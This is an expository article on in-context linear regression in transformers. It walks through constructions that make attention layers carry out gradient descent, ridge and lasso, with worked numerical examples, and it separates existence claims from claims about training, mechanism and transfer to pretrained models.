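# What transformer weights can implement and what training finds in in-context regression

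## The regression task, the transformer layer and four different claims

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors and computes an output at each position by repeatedly mixing information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and large language models now use it. These models show in-context learning: their predictions improve with the examples in the prompt while their weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. For example, a model may read "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and continue with "dog", based on the two translations before it. Since 2022, researchers have tried to show that the computation behind this is a textbook learning algorithm.

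In much of that research, a proof gives explicit transformer weights that make the network carry out a named algorithm. Such a choice of weights is called a construction. Constructions exist for gradient descent, ridge regression and lasso, and for choosing among several algorithms based on the examples. People usually shorten these results to phrases such as "transformers implement gradient descent", which can mean at least four different things. Some of these claims have been proved, and others are open or doubtful.

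### In-context regression

With French nouns, it is hard to know whether a model learns the task from the prompt or recognises one from training. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by replacing words with numbers. For each prompt, they drew a weight vector $w$ of 20 entries from a standard normal distribution, drew input vectors $x_1, x_2, \dots$ in the same way, and set each output to $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The prompt lists the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and ends with a query $x_\star$ without its output. The network has to produce $w \cdot x_\star$ without being given $w$.

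Training consists of many such prompts, each with a new $w$. At every position the network $M_\theta$ (with weights $\theta$) predicts the next output from the pairs so far, and training lowers the average squared error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\big(M_\theta(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_i,y_i,x_{i+1}) - y_{i+1}\big)^2\right].$$

Because $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, storing any particular $w$ is of little use. Garg and colleagues trained a network on 32 million weight vectors and calculated that predicting with the best match among them would still give an error of about 0.2. The network's error was below 0.001 with 40 examples in the prompt. It was similar when the training prompts used only 10,000 distinct vectors, so memorizing the vectors does not explain the result.

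The literature uses the same words for two kinds of learning. Training adjusts $\theta$ by a form of gradient descent over hundreds of thousands of steps. The trained network then estimates $w$ in a single forward pass, with $\theta$ frozen. The claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent concerns only the estimation of $w$.

The details of the task vary between papers, and results for one variant may not hold for another. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) mostly used ten pairs in ten dimensions, with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and scored only the answer to the query. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues) ran its main tests in eight dimensions and added random noise to the outputs in some of them.

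### Least squares, ridge, lasso and gradient descent

Write the $n$ example inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs as a vector $y$. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the linear fit with the smallest squared error on the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{OLS}} = \arg\min_w \sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The formula on the right needs enough examples to determine $w$ uniquely. With fewer examples than dimensions, many vectors fit the examples perfectly, and the usual convention is to choose the shortest.

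Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ on the squared size of the weights, which pulls the estimate towards zero:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

Lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights instead, and this sets some of them exactly to zero:

$$\hat w_{\text{lasso}} = \arg\min_w \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

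Gradient descent (GD) starts from some $w_0$, usually zero, and repeatedly takes a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n}X^\top(Xw_t - y).$$

Preconditioned gradient descent replaces the number $\eta$ with a fixed matrix, so steps can be longer in some directions than in others. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) averages the squared error over the examples in its ridge formula too, so its $\lambda$ is smaller by a factor of $n$, which matters when comparing theorems.

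The best prediction method depends on how the prompts are generated. For Garg and colleagues' noiseless task, it is least squares. If the entries of $w$ have variance $\tau^2$ and the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ has the lowest average error of any method. If only three of the 20 entries of $w$ are nonzero, lasso does better than least squares. A large network that has trained well on one of these distributions should therefore make predictions close to those of the best method for it, whatever computation it uses internally.

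### One function, several algorithms

A function specifies an output for each input, while an algorithm is a sequence of steps that computes the output from the input. Least squares is a function from prompts to predictions, and many algorithms can compute it, as a one-dimensional case shows.

Suppose the two examples $(x, y)$ are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$. The direct method divides the sum of the products $xy$, which is 8, by the sum of the squares $x^2$, which is 5, to get $w = 1.6$. Gradient descent from zero with $\eta = 0.2$ never divides by a quantity computed from the examples. Its first four estimates are 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and later ones get closer to 1.6. A third method takes the examples one at a time, and its estimate is 2 after the first example and 1.6 after the second. In higher dimensions this method uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a matrix inverse when one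 more example arrives. Akyürek and colleagues gave constructions for one such update and for one gradient step. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) makes the same contrast for transformers, with gradient descent using repeated multiplication and addition to reach what the exact formula gets by division.

For a query of 10, all three methods end at 16, so the final answers alone cannot tell them apart. The intermediate numbers differ, and a network that used gradient descent would have to hold something like 0.8 and then 1.2 in its activations, the values it computes on the way to its output. Stopping gradient descent early also changes the function it computes. After four steps it gives 15 for the same query, and a network with few layers has room for only a few steps.

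Comparing outputs can therefore give much stronger evidence against a proposed algorithm than for it. A network whose predictions differ from those of four gradient steps is not running those steps, but matching predictions are consistent with every algorithm that computes the same function. Akyürek and colleagues state explicitly that their measure of agreement between predictions ignores the algorithm behind them.

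### The transformer layer

A transformer represents each item in its input as a vector called a token. In the regression task, a token may hold an input $x_i$, an output $y_i$ or both. In von Oswald and colleagues' basic set-up, each token holds a whole pair $(x_i, y_i)$. A layer updates every token in two stages.

The attention stage moves information between tokens. From each token $h_j$ the layer computes three vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_j = W_Q h_j$, a key $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V h_j$. The query of token $j$ meets the key of each token $i$ in a dot product, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one:

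$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_r \exp(k_r\cdot q_j/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad h_j \leftarrow h_j + P\sum_i a_{ij}\,v_i.$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and $P$ is another learned matrix. Token $j$ receives a weighted average of the values, with most weight on the tokens whose keys match its query. The residual connection adds the result to the old $h_j$, so a layer can make a small change and keep the rest. Most transformers run several attention heads, each with its own matrices, and add up their contributions. In language models, a mask also stops each token from receiving values from later ones.

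The feed-forward stage then treats each token separately:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + W_2\max(0,\, W_1 h_j + b_1) + b_2.$$

Vaswani and colleagues also rescale the tokens after each stage (layer normalisation), a step that many theoretical papers leave out.

Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the raw score as the weight:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + P\sum_i (k_i\cdot q_j)\,v_i.$$

These weights can be negative and need not sum to one. The output is a sum of products of token entries, as is the gradient descent formula above, so attention weights can be chosen to perform a gradient step. Bai and colleagues alter the layer differently, keeping only the positive part of each score and dividing by the number of tokens. They regard this as a technical convenience that leaves the substance unchanged, and they may well be right, but their theorems are about this layer, not the softmax layer that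 language models use.

### Four readings of one sentence

"Transformers implement gradient descent" can make any of four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | What the sentence then means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some weights make the architecture run gradient descent on the examples in the prompt | A proof, usually a construction, with its conditions on inputs, depth and error |
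| Training | A stated training procedure arrives at such weights | A theorem about where the procedure ends up, or repeated training runs with a check of the final weights |
| Mechanism | This particular trained network produces its outputs by gradient descent | Matching predictions, plus tests of the network's weights and intermediate quantities |
| Transfer | Language models pretrained on text run gradient descent when they learn in context | The same tests on those models and on the tasks people give them |

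Existence claims are about expressivity, which is what an architecture can compute for some choice of weights, whether or not training finds them. This is usually clear from the wording of the theorems. Bai and colleagues prove that "there exists" a transformer of a certain depth that comes within a chosen error of the ridge prediction, provided the examples are well-conditioned (roughly, that no direction in the inputs is nearly absent). Akyürek and colleagues describe their proofs as bounds on the layers and width that suffice to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, calls the general theorem that transformers can approximate almost any continuous map "a possibility result, not a training guarantee". For a network the size of the one Garg and colleagues trained, an existence proof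 identifies one setting of 9.5 million weights, or one family of equivalent settings.

Whether training finds such weights is a question about optimisation. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that for a single layer of linear attention and Gaussian inputs, weights that carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent give the lowest possible training loss. A further argument is needed to show that the optimiser reaches those weights. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a convergence theorem and training runs for a related task with two-valued outputs. In the runs, the two weight matrices of a one-layer transformer settled into the pattern that the theory predicts, with one block of each nearly proportional to the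 identity matrix and the other entries close to zero.

A mechanism claim is about one trained network. If it holds, the existence claim also holds for that architecture, because the network's own weights are an example, but an existence claim doesn't imply a mechanism claim. Von Oswald and colleagues move from existence to mechanism between two sections of their paper, the first with "can" in its title and the second with "do". After finding that a trained layer's predictions closely matched those of one step of gradient descent, they conceded that the algorithms "could still be different" and compared the weights as well. Other researchers use probes, small models trained to read a quantity off the activations. In the two-example case above, the quantities might be 0.8 and 1.2. A probe can find a number that the network never uses, so researchers can also intervene by changing the activation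 and checking whether the output moves as it would under gradient descent.

Transfer claims cover pretrained language models, which learned to predict the next word of ordinary text. Every network in the regression experiments was instead trained on prompts made of example pairs, the same format used to test it. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) therefore separates the hypothesis that some transformer weights implement gradient descent in context from the hypothesis that pretrained models do so. Garg and colleagues' network was not trained on text, and a complete account of how it solves regression would still leave open how a language model translates "chien" to "dog".

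## Gradient descent written into attention weights, step by step

Linear attention and a gradient step are both sums of products. Von Oswald and colleagues used this to write one gradient step into a single linear attention layer with four small matrices. Akyürek and colleagues built a gradient step from elementary operations such as copying and multiplying. Their construction takes more layers but keeps the softmax.

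### One layer, one gradient step

In the first construction each token holds one example, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, with the $d$ entries of the input first and the output last. Written as a sum over the examples, one step of gradient descent changes a starting vector $w_0$ by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_0\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

To make predictions, a network doesn't need $\Delta w$ itself. It needs the change in the prediction for a given input $x_j$:

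$$\Delta w\cdot x_j = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i\cdot x_j)\,(w_0\cdot x_i - y_i).$$

Token $j$ in a linear attention layer receives $P\sum_i (k_i\cdot q_j)\,v_i$. The two sums agree, apart from the sign, if the score $k_i\cdot q_j$ equals $x_i\cdot x_j$, the value $v_i$ holds the error $w_0\cdot x_i - y_i$, and $P$ supplies the factor $\eta/n$. The following matrices do this:

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ w_0^\top & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n}\,I .$$

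The key and query matrices copy the input and blank out the output. The value matrix puts the error of the starting weights in the last entry and zeros everywhere else. With these choices the layer adds nothing to the first $d$ entries of token $j$, and the last entry changes from $y_j$ to

$$y_j + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i\cdot x_j)\,(w_0\cdot x_i - y_i) = y_j - \Delta w\cdot x_j .$$

This is Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues. The equality is exact and holds for any inputs and outputs.

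The layer leaves the inputs unchanged and updates the targets, so no token holds the updated weight vector. This is equivalent to updating the weights because the error of $w_0+\Delta w$ on the target $y_i$ equals the error of $w_0$ on the target $y_i - \Delta w\cdot x_i$. Only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the layer's output, and a factor can move from one product to the other, so a family of weight settings implements the same update.

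The query token's output is unknown, so its last entry starts at $-w_0\cdot x_\star$, the negative of the starting prediction. The layer subtracts the change in each token's prediction from its last entry. For the query this change is $\Delta w\cdot x_\star$, so the entry becomes $-(w_0+\Delta w)\cdot x_\star$. This is the new prediction with its sign reversed, so the network has to multiply it by −1 at the end, which the final linear map that transformers usually have can do. If $w_0 = 0$, the query's last entry starts at zero.

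### Three pairs and a query

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs $(1,0)\to 2$, $(0,1)\to -1$ and $(1,1)\to 1$, the query is $(1,2)$, and $w_0=0$ and $\eta=1$. The scores of the query with the three examples are 1, 2 and 3. The values are the outputs with their signs reversed: −2, 1 and −1. The attention sum is therefore

$$\tfrac13\,\big(1\cdot(-2) + 2\cdot 1 + 3\cdot(-1)\big) = -1,$$

and reversing the sign gives the prediction 1. Doing the gradient step by hand gives the same answer. The sum of $y_i x_i$ is $(3,0)$, a third of it is $(1,0)$, and $(1,0)\cdot(1,2)=1$.

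The same layer has also updated the example tokens. The table follows the last entry of each token through two layers.

| Token | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| (0,1) | −1 | −1 | −2/3 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query (1,2) | 0 | −1 | −2/3 |

After the first layer, each example token holds the error of the weights $(1,0)$ on its pair. A second layer with the same matrices uses these errors in place of the outputs. Its sum for the query is $\frac13(1\cdot(-1)+2\cdot 1+0)=\frac13$, so the query's entry goes from −1 to −2/3 and the prediction is 2/3. Computing the second gradient step by hand gives the weights $(4/3,-1/3)$, which also predict 2/3.

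Least squares gives $w=(2,-1)$, which fits all three pairs exactly and predicts 0. Gradient descent approaches 0 slowly. Its prediction after $k\ge 1$ steps is $1.5\cdot(2/3)^k$, so at one step per layer, the transformer needs thirteen layers to come within 0.01.

### Stacking layers

Von Oswald and colleagues noted that $K$ copies of the layer give $K$ steps. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, considered the extension to several layers unclear and supplied a formal proof. They start from $w_0=0$ and show by induction that after $l$ layers the last entry of token $j$ is

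$$\delta_j^{(l)} = y_j - w^{(l)}\cdot x_j ,$$

where $w^{(l)}$ is the weight vector after $l$ steps of gradient descent.

Their proof requires that the query not receive values from itself. This makes no difference in the first layer, because the query's last entry is zero. By the second layer that entry is −1, and the layer would treat it as the error on a fourth example. In the three-pair prompt the query's score with itself is 5, so including it would change the second prediction from 2/3 to −1. Von Oswald and colleagues also exclude the query, but they add that this hardly matters when $w_0$ is close to zero, which is true only of the first layer.

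With the mask used in language models, the same matrices implement a different and usually worse algorithm. Example $j$ now gets its correction only from examples 1 to $j$, so the tokens no longer share one weight vector. On the three pairs, the first layer still gives the query a prediction of 1, but the second layer leaves it at 1 instead of moving it to 2/3. The limit can also change. If the pairs come in the order $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$, adding layers brings the prediction to −1/2, while the least-squares answer is 0 in any order. Ding and colleagues identify the limit as online gradient descent, which goes through the examples one at a time, and show that it need not reach the best linear fit even with unlimited examples.

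### A gradient step from four operations

Akyürek and colleagues start from a standard decoder, the masked kind of transformer that language models use, with softmax attention, layer normalisation and a smooth feed-forward nonlinearity called GeLU. Inputs and outputs sit in separate tokens. They define four operations:

- *mov* copies some entries of one token into the same or a later token.
- *mul* multiplies two matrices or vectors stored in the same token.
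- *div* divides some entries by the absolute value of another.
- *aff* takes a fixed linear combination of stored entries and adds a constant.

Their Lemma 1 shows that one transformer layer can carry out any one of these. Copying relies on the position vectors added to the tokens, which can be set to make one score so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on the chosen token.

The other operations exploit the nonlinear parts of the layer. Multiplication uses the curve of GeLU near zero, where

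$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big(\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b)-\mathrm{GeLU}(a)-\mathrm{GeLU}(b)\big)\approx ab .$$

For $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$ the left side is 0.0195, against a true product of 0.02, and scaling the numbers down first shrinks the error further. Adding a very large constant instead moves the input to where GeLU is almost a straight line, so a sum passes through unchanged. Division uses layer normalisation, which divides a token by the spread of its entries. If two spare entries hold a large multiple of $c$ and its negative, the spread is nearly proportional to $c$, so normalising amounts to dividing by $c$.

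Theorem 1 then chains nine of these operations into one gradient step on one example, including a ridge penalty $\lambda$:

$$w' = w - 2\alpha\big((w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i + \lambda w\big).$$

The network copies $x_i$ into the token that holds $y_i$, computes $w\cdot x_i$, subtracts $y_i$ and multiplies the result by $x_i$. It then writes down $w$, adds the penalty term, forms $w'$, copies $w'$ to the query's token and multiplies it by the query. (The appendix prints the penalty with a minus sign, but the theorem still holds because an affine operation handles either sign.) The number of layers does not grow with the dimension $d$, while the width (the number of entries per token) grows in proportion to $d$. Theorem 2 gives the same kind of result for one step of the exact ridge formula, with a width proportional to $d^2$.

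Unlike the one-layer construction, this one holds the weight vector in its activations, and it runs gradient descent on one example per step. With $\alpha=1/2$ and no penalty, the pair $(1,0)\to 2$ gives $w=(2,0)$ and a prediction of 2. The pair $(0,1)\to -1$ then gives $(2,-1)$ and a prediction of 0, and the last pair changes nothing. One pass reaches the least-squares answer because the inputs were chosen conveniently. On the same prompt, the one-layer construction predicts 1 and then 2/3. Both methods are called gradient descent, so a researcher testing a trained network has to specify which one they mean.

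### What the two theorems assume

| | Von Oswald and colleagues, Proposition 1 | Akyürek and colleagues, Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Linear, no softmax | Softmax with nearly all weight on one token |
| Tokens | $x_i$ and $y_i$ together | $x_i$ and $y_i$ separate |
| Mask | None between examples; query excluded from the sum | Tokens receive nothing from later ones |
| Other parts | None | GeLU, layer normalisation, designed position vectors |
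| Examples per step | All $n$ | One |
| Step size | $\eta/n$, stored in $P$ | $\alpha$, independent of $n$ |
| Prompt length | Fixed by $P$ | Limited by the number of layers |
| Accuracy | Exact | As close as numerical precision allows |

Von Oswald and colleagues relax several of their assumptions. Their Proposition 3 handles inputs and outputs in separate tokens by adding a layer before the gradient step. In that layer, each input token uses position vectors to find the next token and copies the output stored there. As written, this copies from a later token, which a causal mask forbids. Akyürek and colleagues avoid the problem by copying the input forward into the output's token. Von Oswald and colleagues' Proposition 2 puts a feed-forward stage before the attention, so the layer takes a gradient step on a linear model of the transformed inputs and can fit curved functions.

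Bringing back the softmax is harder. Write $s_i = x_i\cdot x_\star$ for the scores, $\bar s$ for their average and $c$ for a small scaling factor. Softmax applied to $c\,s_i$ gives weights of roughly $\frac1n\big(1+c(s_i-\bar s)\big)$. The 1 adds a plain average of the outputs that has no place in a gradient step. A second head with scores $-c\,s_i$ produces the same average, and subtracting one head from the other removes it:

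$$\frac{2c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)\,y_i .$$

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed this two-head correction. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyses softmax layers with several heads more fully and describes the outcome as one step of "debiased" gradient descent, because of the subtracted average. With inputs centred on zero and a long prompt, $\bar s$ is close to zero and the correction is minor. In the three-pair example, however, $\bar s = 2$, and with $2c=1$ the formula predicts −1/3, while the plain gradient step gives 1. The softmax version therefore approximates gradient descent well on long prompts but can do so poorly on short ones.

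### The step size that depends on the prompt

The matrix $P=\frac{\eta}{n}I$ depends on the number of examples, $n$. Shen and colleagues object that a transformer's weights are fixed while $n$ varies from prompt to prompt, and that the construction does not explain how a network would arrive at the right value. They add that $\eta/n$ is infinite when there are no examples.

The three-pair prompt illustrates the objection. Listing every pair three times doesn't change the average loss, so the gradient step stays the same. But the attention sum triples, so a layer that still has $P=\frac13 I$ takes steps three times too long. One, two and three such layers predict 3, −6 and 12, respectively.

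Von Oswald and colleagues point out that training can set the step size by picking the value that gives the lowest average error across the training tasks. This is enough if every prompt has the same number of examples, because $P$ then only has to hold one number, $\eta/n$. A prompt with no examples isn't a problem either, even though $\eta/n$ is infinite at $n = 0$, because the attention sum is empty and any finite $P$ leaves the prediction at its starting value.

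When the prompt length varies, a learned step size helps much less. Suppose the inputs have $d$ independent standard normal entries, the outputs have no noise and the hidden $w$ has no preferred direction. After one step from zero, the average squared error, as a fraction of the error from always answering zero, is

$$1 - 2\eta + \eta^2\,\frac{n+d+1}{n}.$$

The best step size is $\eta = n/(n+d+1)$, which makes the best entry in $P$ equal to $1/(n+d+1)$. A layer tuned to ten examples in ten dimensions therefore learns $1/21$, which reduces the error to 52% of what it would be if the layer ignored the examples. With forty examples, the same layer's error rises to 182% of that baseline, while a layer tuned to forty would reach 22%.

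Softmax removes most of this problem because its weights always sum to one. Listing every pair three times changes nothing, since each copy gets a third of the original pair's weight. In the calculation above, a layer that averages over the examples and keeps the step size it learned at ten examples would have an error of 34% at forty. This error is not optimal, but more examples now help. He and colleagues report that their trained softmax layers adapt to new prompt lengths without rescaling, while linear attention needs an explicit factor for the length. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) bounds the error of a trained softmax layer at a new prompt length and also attributes this adaptation to softmax's normalisation.

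So Shen and colleagues' objection holds for the linear construction as stated, but not for softmax attention, which the language models they have in mind use. A learned step size doesn't address their broader complaint that nobody derived these matrices from training on text.

### What an existence proof settles

Each of the two constructions gives explicit weights that implement gradient descent on linear regression. Either one is enough to show that a network with frozen weights can fit a new function to new data, which was reasonable to doubt.

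Proposition 1 also bounds the size of the network needed. $K$ gradient steps in $d$ dimensions take at most $K$ layers with one attention head each, and tokens of $d+1$ entries. For ten steps on Garg and colleagues' 20-dimensional task, that is forty 21-by-21 matrices, or 17,640 parameters, compared with 9.5 million in the network they trained. Akyürek and colleagues contrast bounds of this kind with older general theorems about what transformers can compute, which tend to require very deep networks, extreme numerical precision or an external memory.

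These are upper bounds, and a network may well do better. The one-layer construction leaves the input entries of every token unchanged, but von Oswald and colleagues show that the same head can update them too. With $I$ in the upper left block of $W_V$ and $-\gamma I$ in the upper left block of $P$, the layer also replaces each input $x_j$ by $x_j-\gamma\sum_i (x_i\cdot x_j)\,x_i$. For a suitable $\gamma$, this shrinks the inputs along the directions in which the examples vary most, so later gradient steps converge faster. $K$ layers can therefore get closer to the least-squares answer than $K$ ordinary gradient steps.

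The construction of Akyürek and colleagues uses about nine layers per example, so a single pass through the forty examples in their experiments would take more than 300 layers. The best-performing network in those experiments had 16 layers, too few to process the examples one at a time in this way.

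## What the theorems say about ridge, lasso and algorithm selection

The constructions so far all take gradient steps. Akyürek and colleagues also constructed a transformer that computes ridge regression from its exact formula. Bai and colleagues later gave constructions for lasso and for networks that run several methods and use the one that suits the prompt. The example is still the prompt with the three pairs $(1,0)\to 2$, $(0,1)\to -1$ and $(1,1)\to 1$ and the query $(1,2)$.

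### Ridge regression, one example at a time

The ridge formula needs the inverse of $X^\top X+\lambda I$, and no layer inverts a matrix. The Sherman–Morrison formula gets around this by correcting a known inverse each time an example $x$ arrives:

$$(A+xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}x\,x^\top A^{-1}}{1+x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

The only division is by a single number, which the *div* operation can handle. The process starts from $A=\lambda I$, whose inverse is $I/\lambda$.

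Theorem 2 of Akyürek and colleagues shows that a transformer can perform one such update and predict with the result. The proof uses thirteen operations, each taking one layer. The network first copies $x_1$ into the token that holds $y_1$. It then multiplies the stored inverse $A^{-1}$ by $x_1$ on the right and, separately, by $x_1^\top$ on the left. It multiplies these two products to form a $d\times d$ matrix, divides that matrix by $1+x_1^\top A^{-1}x_1$, and subtracts the result from the old inverse to get the new one. Multiplying the new inverse by $x_1$ and $y_1$ gives the weights, which the network copies to the query's token and multiplies by the query.

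With $\lambda=1$, the three pairs change the inverse and the weights as follows.

| Pair just used | Inverse | Weights | Prediction for (1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $(1,0)\to2$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1/2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| $(0,1)\to-1$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1/2&0\\0&1/2\end{pmatrix}$ | (1, −1/2) | 0 |
| $(1,1)\to1$ | $\begin{pmatrix}3/8&-1/8\\-1/8&3/8\end{pmatrix}$ | (9/8, −3/8) | 3/8 |

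The last row is the ridge solution. A network that processes several examples must also add up the vectors $y_i x_i$, because the regression weights are the current inverse times that sum. The theorem covers a single update, and Akyürek and colleagues leave the rest to stacked groups of layers.

The main difficulty with the exact formula is storage. The layout in the proof keeps three $d\times d$ matrices in one token and takes $3d^2+5d+3$ entries, which is 1,303 for 20 dimensions and 235 for eight. Akyürek and colleagues trained networks on eight-dimensional problems, and those with 16 entries per token already predicted much like ridge regression, so they can't have been storing these matrices the way the proof does. Depth is as much of a problem as in the gradient construction, since forty examples require 520 layers.

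### Ridge by repeated gradient steps

Bai and colleagues reach the ridge weights by gradient descent, so the depth of their network depends on the accuracy wanted and on how well-conditioned the examples are, and the number of examples drops out. Every token holds $x_i$, $y_i$, a copy of the current weight vector $\hat w$ (zero at the start), a constant 1 and a flag that marks the examples. With $N$ tokens and $M$ heads, one attention layer computes

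$$h_i \leftarrow h_i+\frac1N\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max(0,\;q_i^m\cdot k_j^m)\,v_j^m .$$

The score computes the error and the value supplies the input, the reverse of their roles in von Oswald and colleagues' layer. The query vector holds $\hat w$, the key holds $x_j$ and $y_j$, and their product is the error $\hat w\cdot x_j-y_j$. The value is $-\eta x_j$, which the layer weights by the score and adds to $\hat w$. Since $\max(0,\cdot)$ sets negative scores to zero, a second head computes the error with the opposite sign. Together the two heads take an exact gradient step, because $z=\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)$. A third head can subtract $\eta\lambda\hat w$ for the ridge penalty. The final layer multiplies $\hat w$ by the query input.

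This arrangement avoids two difficulties of the linear-attention version. The layer divides by the number of tokens, so the step no longer grows with the length of the prompt. No layer changes the $x_j$ and $y_j$ stored in the example tokens, so the query's token can run the gradient steps on its own copy of $\hat w$ even under the causal mask that language models use. Bai and colleagues add two layers that combine separate input and output tokens, and state that their ridge and lasso constructions then carry over to masked transformers.

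Their Theorem 4 gives the depth. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $X^\top X/n$, which measure how much the inputs vary in their flattest and steepest directions. Let $B_x$ bound the length of the inputs and $B_w$ be at least twice the length of the ridge weights. Then

$$L=\left\lceil 2\kappa\log\frac{B_xB_w}{2\varepsilon}\right\rceil+1,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\beta+\lambda}{\alpha+\lambda},$$

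layers with at most three heads each, and no feed-forward stage, bring the prediction within $\varepsilon$ of ridge regression.

For the three pairs, $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=1/3$. The theorem's objective averages the loss over the pairs, so a penalty of 1 becomes $\lambda=1/3$, which gives $\kappa=2$. With a step size of 3/4, the first three predictions are 3/4, 9/16 and 15/32, and each further step halves the distance to 3/8. Seven steps bring the prediction within 0.01 of 3/8, and the final multiplication adds an eighth layer. The theorem's formula gives 24 layers even with the tightest bounds this prompt allows, and about nine more for each further decimal place of accuracy.

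Only the transformer's depth depends on the required accuracy $\varepsilon$. The number of heads stays at three, and the theorem bounds the size of the weights by $4R+8/(\beta+\lambda)$, where $R$ is the largest of $B_xB_w$, the bound $B_y$ on the outputs, and 1. Akyürek and colleagues' proof instead relies on constants that grow with the required precision, and Bai and colleagues point out that it gives no explicit error bound.

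However, $\kappa$ can be large. For forty noiseless examples in 20 dimensions with standard normal inputs, a standard estimate of the eigenvalues puts $\kappa$ for least squares near 34, and the formula then gives roughly 400 layers for an accuracy of 0.01. The networks that Bai and colleagues trained on this task had 12 layers. The bound is loose, as the small example shows, and it does not explain the accuracy of those networks.

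### Lasso through the feed-forward stage

The lasso penalty has a kink at zero, and plain gradient descent rarely lands exactly there. Bai and colleagues use proximal gradient descent, which takes a gradient step on the squared error and then applies soft-thresholding to each entry. This moves the entry towards zero by $\tau=\eta\lambda$, or sets it to zero if it was closer than that:

$$S_\tau(z)=z-\max(0,z+\tau)+\max(0,z-\tau)+\tau .$$

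The residual connection already carries the $z$ on the right. The rest takes a constant and two feed-forward units per entry, for a total of $2d$ units, the width that Theorem 10 allows. Attention therefore computes the gradient step, and the feed-forward stage makes the weights sparse.

For the three pairs, a lasso penalty of 1 on half the summed squared error again corresponds to $\lambda=1/3$ in the averaged form. With $\eta=1$, the first gradient step gives $(1,0)$, and thresholding by 1/3 leaves $(2/3,0)$. The second gradient step gives $(11/9,-2/9)$. The second entry is smaller than 1/3 in absolute value, so thresholding sets it to zero and leaves $(8/9,0)$. After $k$ layers the weights are $(1-3^{-k},0)$, which approach the lasso solution $(1,0)$ and its prediction of 1 for the query.

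| | Theorem 2 of Akyürek and colleagues (one ridge update) | Theorem 4 of Bai and colleagues (ridge) | Theorem 10 of Bai and colleagues (lasso) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Thirteen per example | $\lceil 2\kappa\log(B_xB_w/2\varepsilon)\rceil+1$ | $\lceil \beta B_w^2/\varepsilon\rceil+1$ |
| Heads per layer | No count given | At most 3 | At most 2 |
| Token width grows with | $d^2$ | $d$ | $d$ |
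| Feed-forward stage | Needed for products | None | Up to $2d$ units |
| What comes within $\varepsilon$ | No explicit bound | The prediction | The value of the lasso objective |

The number of layers grows with $1/\varepsilon$ for lasso but only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$ for ridge, because the lasso theorem makes no assumption about the flattest direction of the inputs. The lasso theorem therefore also holds when there are fewer examples than dimensions, which is where lasso is useful. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ it allows 401 layers for the three-pair prompt, although two steps bring the objective within 0.005 of its minimum. The prediction after those two steps is still 8/9, off by 0.11, so a small gap in the objective is a weaker guarantee than a small gap in the prediction.

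A sharper analysis for truly sparse problems reduces the depth. If $s$ of the $d$ entries of the hidden vector are nonzero, Theorem 11 gives a network whose error exceeds the noise by a fraction of order $s\log d/n$, with depth proportional to $1+d/n$ (up to logarithmic factors, and for a fixed noise level). With three nonzero entries out of 20, $s\log d$ is about 9, compared with $d = 20$ for least squares.

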